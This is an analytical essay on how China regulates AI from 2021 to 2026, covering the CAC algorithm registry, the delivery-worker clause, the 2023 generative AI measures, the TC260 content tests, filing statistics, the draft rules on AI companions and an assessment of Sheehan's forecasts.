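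Officials did not necessarily understand the information they collected. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language. At first the registry gave the CAC a list of systems and someone to question about each one. It became more like a licence only after ChatGPT's release.

### Do the rules bind anyone?

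Sheehan argues that China's AI rules change how companies build their products, though he accepts that there is some basis for the view of some foreign critics that the rules are meaningless because Xi and the CCP can ignore them whenever they like. An engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told him in July 2022 that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan claimed in a public filing that its software calculated four delivery times and used the longest. The manager's account is better evidence than the filing, because a company has an obvious reason to look obedient in public.

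Fear of fines can't explain much of this obedience. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Rogier Creemers called the draft's maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, about US$4,600, minimal for companies with billions in turnover. The final rules raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan but left penalties for breaking the clause on workers to other laws. Companies have more reason to fear what happened to Toutiao, whose downloads the CAC blocked before it had any rules specifically on recommendation algorithms. The rules set out what the CAC wants from companies, but its power over them doesn't depend on the rules.

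Changing an algorithm also does not necessarily improve anyone's working life, and Sheehan did not try to measure whether it had. Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants?* connects riders' poor protection to the companies treating them as independent contractors, which the clause on algorithms does not prohibit. Riders still rarely signed formal labour contracts in December 2024, according to TechNode's *Meituan pilots policy to log off overworked delivery riders automatically* (2024). Meituan was then only testing forced breaks, three years after the rules had listed rest as a right. The Next Web describes more specific rules on platform work, under which an app must stop sending orders to workers who have reached their limit on hours.

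The authorities' treatment of labour organisers is stronger evidence that the worker clause does not limit the CCP. Chen Guojiang, a Beijing delivery rider, spent 26 days in detention after his chat group organised a strike in 2019. By 2021 he had a network of 14,000 members, and that February the authorities arrested him again after he criticised an Ele.me bonus scheme, according to Global Voices' *China pledges to improve conditions of delivery workers* (2021). They charged him with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". He had called on the government to regulate gig work more, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chen Guojiang "Mengzhu"*.

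A US congressional commission on China, CECC (2022), reported that the authorities appeared to have released Chen in January 2022, so he was probably still in custody on 31 December 2021, when four government bodies signed rules that partly met his demands. The commission also reported that Fang Ran, a graduate student, was detained in August 2021, the same month as the draft rules. It cited his case as an example of how local authorities treat people who research workers' rights or campaign for them. Sociologists' findings could influence the law through a popular magazine, but neither researchers nor riders had a secure right to criticise or organise.

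Sheehan recognises this pattern, writing that the party-state arrests people who organise without permission while adopting policies to address the cause of public anger. In his view, the rules give citizens "meaningful protection" from companies but not from the party-state. Creemers made a similar point about the 2021 draft, which did not cover algorithms used by government bodies. Sheehan's reply to the critics is therefore convincing about companies, but it doesn't answer their point about the CCP's own power. Many people influenced the drafting, which is evidence that the CCP takes advice, but it can do so without accepting limits on its power.

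Most of the drafting also took place in private. A single rule may involve more than 100 outside experts, some of whom write parts of the text. The draft then circulates among the CAC's bureaus and other ministries before the public sees it. Sheehan could reconstruct these stages, but he usually could not tell who had objected to a clause or what they got in return. Advisers who are willing to talk to a foreign researcher may also describe the process as more open than other advisers would.

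### Other accounts of the motives

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Sheehan that fear of losing control over public discussion was the main reason for China's early action on AI. But Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, gives much more weight than he does to economic growth and much less to social protection. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, buys their products and supplies them with data, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. She argues that job losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy had not yet become serious threats to stability, and that newer AI laws do little to protect the public.

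Most of her evidence comes from the 2023 rules on generative AI and from local laws, so it does not overturn Sheehan's account of 2021 and 2022. The delivery case seems to count against her because harm to workers did lead to a new clause, but it also fits her view that officials act once a harm becomes politically dangerous. Riders had faced these conditions for years, and the rules changed only after the public became angry.

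Zhang also offers a different answer to the critics who call the rules meaningless. Chinese officials are accountable to their superiors and follow current policy where a law is vague, so companies read a new law for signs of how strict officials will be. Her example is a legal structure that almost all Chinese technology companies had used to get around limits on foreign investment. A 2015 draft law proposed stricter controls on it, but the final law of 2019 left them out, and many investors took this to mean that the structure was allowed. On this view, a rule's wording matters a great deal even if no court enforces it, and changes between drafts are especially informative.

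Two of the specialists who commented on the 2021 draft for DigiChina stressed other motives. Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, saw the draft as part of a campaign against large platforms that had expanded for years with little regulation. Creemers emphasised the CCP's paternalism about the morality of online services, a concern that extends well beyond political content. These motives overlap with Sheehan's. A ban on addictive algorithms, for example, could count as consumer protection, moral guidance or a restraint on powerful companies, so any ranking of the motives depends partly on how the researcher labels each clause.

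The timing of the rules also matters. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes Chinese regulation as cycles of easing and tightening. The CAC wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms during the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, when officials had strong political support for being strict and did not yet have a pressing economic reason to relax.

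## Evidence from how the rules changed after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC and two ministries had signed the deep synthesis rules. Officials had written those rules with deepfakes in mind, and the CAC soon began work on new ones. The new rules are a useful test of Sheehan's ranking of motives because by 2023 China had fallen behind in AI and its economy was weak, which gave officials good reason to go easy on AI companies. If information control was their overriding goal, they should have compromised on it less than on their other aims.

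### The 2023 rules on generative AI

In April 2023 the CAC published its draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Article 4 required everything a service generated to be "true and accurate". Article 7 required companies to ensure that their training data was truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. No company could have fully met these requirements, because large language models learn from millions of websites and sometimes make things up.

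Seven government bodies issued the final rules in July. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) differs from the draft in several ways.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
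| Training data | Companies must ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Companies must take "effective measures" to increase them |
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop the output, correct the model and report to regulators, with no fixed deadline |
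| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban removed |
| Largest fine set by the rules | 100,000 yuan | None |
| Foreign services | No separate article | The CAC can have them blocked |
| Political content | Long list of banned material | List kept, with harm to national security and "the nation's image" added |

Officials mostly relaxed rules affecting accuracy, companies' costs or users' privacy. They kept the political bans, and Article 4 now covers users of the services as well as providers. The power to block foreign services addressed a real gap: ChatGPT logins were on sale on the Chinese shopping site Taobao soon after the chatbot's release, according to Sun and Zeng in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

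These changes support Sheehan's view that information control came first. They are weaker evidence for the second goal he identifies, protecting people from AI's social and ethical effects, because companies regained the freedom to profile their users. That change fits better with Zhang's argument that economic growth outweighs social protection.

Chinese scholars had pressed for softer rules, holding roundtables and publishing articles that proposed new wording. In their 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan write that large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes, particularly Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. Sun and Zeng also mention feedback from the phone maker Xiaomi, the facial recognition companies SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes linked to the industry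 ministry, but say only that it appears to have mattered.

Sheehan gave a different emphasis in an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*. He said the CAC "watered down" the text because other parts of the bureaucracy objected to sacrificing the whole AI industry to censor language models. The signatures fit this account. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, signed the final version second, ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese government.

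None of these accounts establishes who changed which clause. In his 2024 paper, Sheehan promised a third paper in the series, on the debates behind these rules. The 2025 paper covers those debates in a few paragraphs and does not trace individual clauses to their sources, although Sheehan had done so earlier for the clause on delivery workers.

According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the final rules internally on 23 May 2023. The youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023, which Singer and Sheehan cite as one of the economic pressures on Beijing, therefore came too late to influence that decision. Growth of only 3.1% in 2022 and the American restrictions on chip exports of October 2022 are more plausible influences.

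### From registration to testing

Regulators still limited what companies could release under the softer text. The 2023 rules left the algorithm registry's formal procedure unchanged, but Sheehan reports that in practice regulators began to delay accepting a filing until they were satisfied with the model. By early September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly "received approval" to offer their services to the public, wording that describes licensing more than registration.

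At first, companies and regulators decided informally what counted as safe enough. In October 2023, TC260 published draft tests. Less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited the share of sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer.

A national standard developed from this work took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the tests in full. Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". Staff then examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. When software checks a larger sample, at least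 98% must pass.

The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, ranging from inciting subversion to age discrimination and copyright infringement. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, such as those plainly inviting illegal content, and no more than 5% of ordinary questions on subjects that include China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

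To pass, a company therefore has to train its chatbot to give acceptable answers about politics, and can't just make it refuse to discuss the subject. This is closer to how the CCP guides the news than to blocking a list of words. CSET notes that the earlier TC260 documents cover both risks that other countries also recognise, such as leaks of personal data, and guidelines on answering questions about Chinese politics and history.

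A model could meet the 90% threshold despite making many political errors. The eight risks under "socialist core values" each need at least 50 questions, so together they account for at least 400 in a bank of 2,000. If they account for exactly 400, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200. A model could fail half of those and still pass if it answered everything else well. The refusal test would catch some of these failures, but probably not a mild judgement like ChatYuan's remark that the economic outlook was "not optimistic". Companies also build their own question banks, so a high score is weak evidence of what users can get a model to say.

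Formal tests are only part of how regulators control AI models. Before visiting the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Sheehan expected the CAC to have become fairly relaxed about enforcement, but entrepreneurs there changed his mind. He told Colville that officials were still constantly testing models and changing what counted as unacceptable "every day, every week". The entrepreneurs were describing their own dealings with the regulator, so their accounts are better evidence of enforcement than the wording of the rules, though they may not represent every company.

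The number of approved services has grown quickly. Companies had completed 64 filings by the end of 2023 and completed another 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 more in 2025, for a total of 748. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives a total of 796 for the end of February 2026. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 72 in March and April, which brings the total to 868.

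Singer and Sheehan treat the rise in filings from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that Beijing has become confident in its ability to control what models say. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the rules were in force for less than five months of 2023. The monthly rate rose from roughly 14 in that period to 20 in 2024 and 37 in 2025, then fell to 30 in the first four months of 2026. Filings may also have risen because more companies applied. The totals leave out applications that regulators refused or delayed, which would be better evidence of how strict the regulators were.

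### Does it matter if a chatbot slips?

Singer and Sheehan suggest why the CCP might tolerate some failures. A single social media post can reach millions of people, whereas a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. If it accidentally gives someone a forbidden view of Taiwan or of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, only that person sees it. Officials may therefore have decided that language models are less dangerous than they first feared.

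The argument is somewhat persuasive. A viral post also shows readers that many others have seen it, which can make them more willing to speak or act, while a chatbot's private answer gives no such signal. If the user posts a screenshot of the answer, it is then on social media, which censors already know how to police.

But a model may give thousands of people much the same wrong answer to the same question, and other apps can build on the same model. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, cites a CAC report that these services had more than 600 million registered users by December 2024. If 600,000 people each asked one sensitive question and 10% of the answers were unacceptable, there would be 60,000 unwanted answers, none of them on a public page where a censor could find and delete it.

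The CCP's dispute with Toutiao raises another difficulty, because it was partly about personalised news, and chatbots personalise information even further. The two cases are not identical, though, because Toutiao could still spread one story to a huge audience.

Singer and Sheehan offer the argument only as a possible explanation and cite no official who has made it. The CAC's constant testing and the *Wall Street Journal*'s December 2025 report that chatbots particularly trouble Beijing suggest that the CAC still considers individual answers important. The one-to-one argument is a plausible reason for officials to accept a 90% pass rate, but a much weaker reason to think they have stopped worrying.

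### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan also argue that the CCP puts economic growth first when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. They think a booming economy also makes strict rules more likely, because it can better absorb their cost. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | China's position in AI, as Beijing saw it | Economy | Policy |
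|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | First algorithm rules and action against big technology companies |
| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, with a property crisis | Softer generative AI rules |
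| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | Close to the best American models | Still weak | Signs of tighter control alongside a drive to spread AI |

For the first period, the analysts cite a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a jump in China's share of global investment in AI start-ups, from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Chinese companies then came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, which gave leaders the confidence to be strict. In the second period, regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group. ChatGPT ended that confidence, which returned in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the most advanced American ones.

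The theory explains the softening of 2023 well, but four periods provide only three changes of direction to test it against. Singer and Sheehan also chose each period's start and end after seeing which policies Beijing adopted, so a good fit is not very surprising.

The economic half of the theory, that regulators tighten rules when the economy is strong, fits the first change of direction poorly. Rules were loose while growth was about 6.5%, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3%. Regulators stopped Ant's listing that November, before the rebound of 2021. Technological confidence may still explain the change.

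Content control also follows these periods less closely than policy towards the industry does. The attacks on Toutiao, the ban on Neihan Duanzi and the first rules on deepfakes all came during the supposedly permissive Go-Go Era. The rules of 2021 and 2022 grew out of those disputes, so their timing partly reflects how long drafting takes. In April 2023, when China was behind and its economy was struggling, the CAC still produced an extremely strict draft. The theory seems better at describing how far economic officials can restrain the CAC than what the CAC wants.

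TC260's tests support the same conclusion. The October 2023 draft, from the Catch-Up Era, set a 90% threshold for acceptable answers, and the standard that took effect two years later kept it. The limit on bad training data also stayed nearly the same, even though Beijing's technological confidence changed a great deal over those two years.

Since 2025 the theory has been hard to test because its two drivers point in opposite directions. Chinese AI looked strong, but the economy was weak, and venture capital for AI start-ups fell by almost half year on year in the first quarter of 2025. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that this makes Beijing's next moves harder to predict. They saw early signs of tightening, including reports that officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its employees had given up their passports.

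Those measures protect technology and state secrets and have little to do with what people in China can read. The same is true of the export controls on 23 AI technologies that China proposed in October 2026, which AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A government can guard its engineers more closely without changing its rules on chatbots, so evidence of tighter control over technology should not count as evidence of tighter censorship, or the reverse.

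The rules on labelling AI-generated content are more relevant, but they are weak evidence of a turn towards control because they mainly made an existing duty more precise. The deep synthesis rules had required labels since January 2023. The CAC and other regulators adopted the new rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September, with a national standard ready the same day. Companies must add visible labels and put hidden ones in a file's metadata.

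### Rules for AI companions

In the last days of 2025 the CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic interactive AI", meaning systems that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft rules as a significant move beyond the early focus on online content. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, and remind them to take a break after two hours. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. Services would not be allowed to imitate an elderly user's relatives.

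The draft's scope was unclear because almost any chatbot can hold an emotional conversation. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on TC260, proposed three signs of an emotional interaction: the system actively recognises emotions, the emotions it recognises affect its answers, and it uses a structured style of empathy. A conversation with any two of these signs would fall under the rules.

The most burdensome requirement was that companies get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. Existing standards let companies use this data unless the user opts out. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften or drop the requirement, because losing the data would seriously hurt Chinese AI companies. In February 2026 the CAC was still collecting comments.

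These rules are the best evidence for Sheehan's second goal since the delivery workers' clause. They also count against Zhang's view that officials act on a harm only once it becomes politically dangerous. China had not had a highly publicised suicide linked to a chatbot, and Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of an American mother who sued Character.ai after her son's death. Like the earlier rules, the draft relies on supervision by the CAC, whereas California's similar law lets users sue.

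### How Sheehan's forecasts turned out

Sheehan hoped that tracing old rules would help him predict new ones. The clearest of several forecasts in his 2023 paper concerned a national AI law. The State Council had put a draft law on its legislative plan that May, as Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) records. Sheehan wrote that there was no firm deadline, but that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and then take another 6 to 18 months to revise. He based this partly on the history of internet regulation, in which narrow rules accumulated until China passed a broad Cybersecurity Law.

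That forecast was wrong. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law, but the government held back. By September 2024 Sheehan thought the text was probably at least two years away. The 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper reports that China had delayed the law in favour of gradual changes to existing rules. Officials had seen ChatGPT force the European Union to rethink its AI Act at a late stage, and Sheehan thought they might not want to fix rules in law while the technology was changing quickly. He correctly forecast that China would keep issuing narrower rules.

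He also suggested that the CAC's leading role could become "more tenuous" as regulation moved beyond online content. This was partly right. The NDRC, which his 2023 account of the most important agencies had left out, gained influence over AI policy. The CCP's top leaders also began to treat AI as a question of national power. In July 2024 they called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appeared in a passage about threats such as disasters and disease, separate from their concerns about content. Sheehan (2024) noted in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that several parts of the state were competing to lead AI governance.

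Yet the CAC kept control of the rules for chatbots. It continued to test models and approve filings, and when regulation expanded beyond political content to emotional dependence and self-harm, the CAC wrote the draft rules. Sheehan had expected new subjects to weaken the CAC's position, but in this case they gave it more to regulate.
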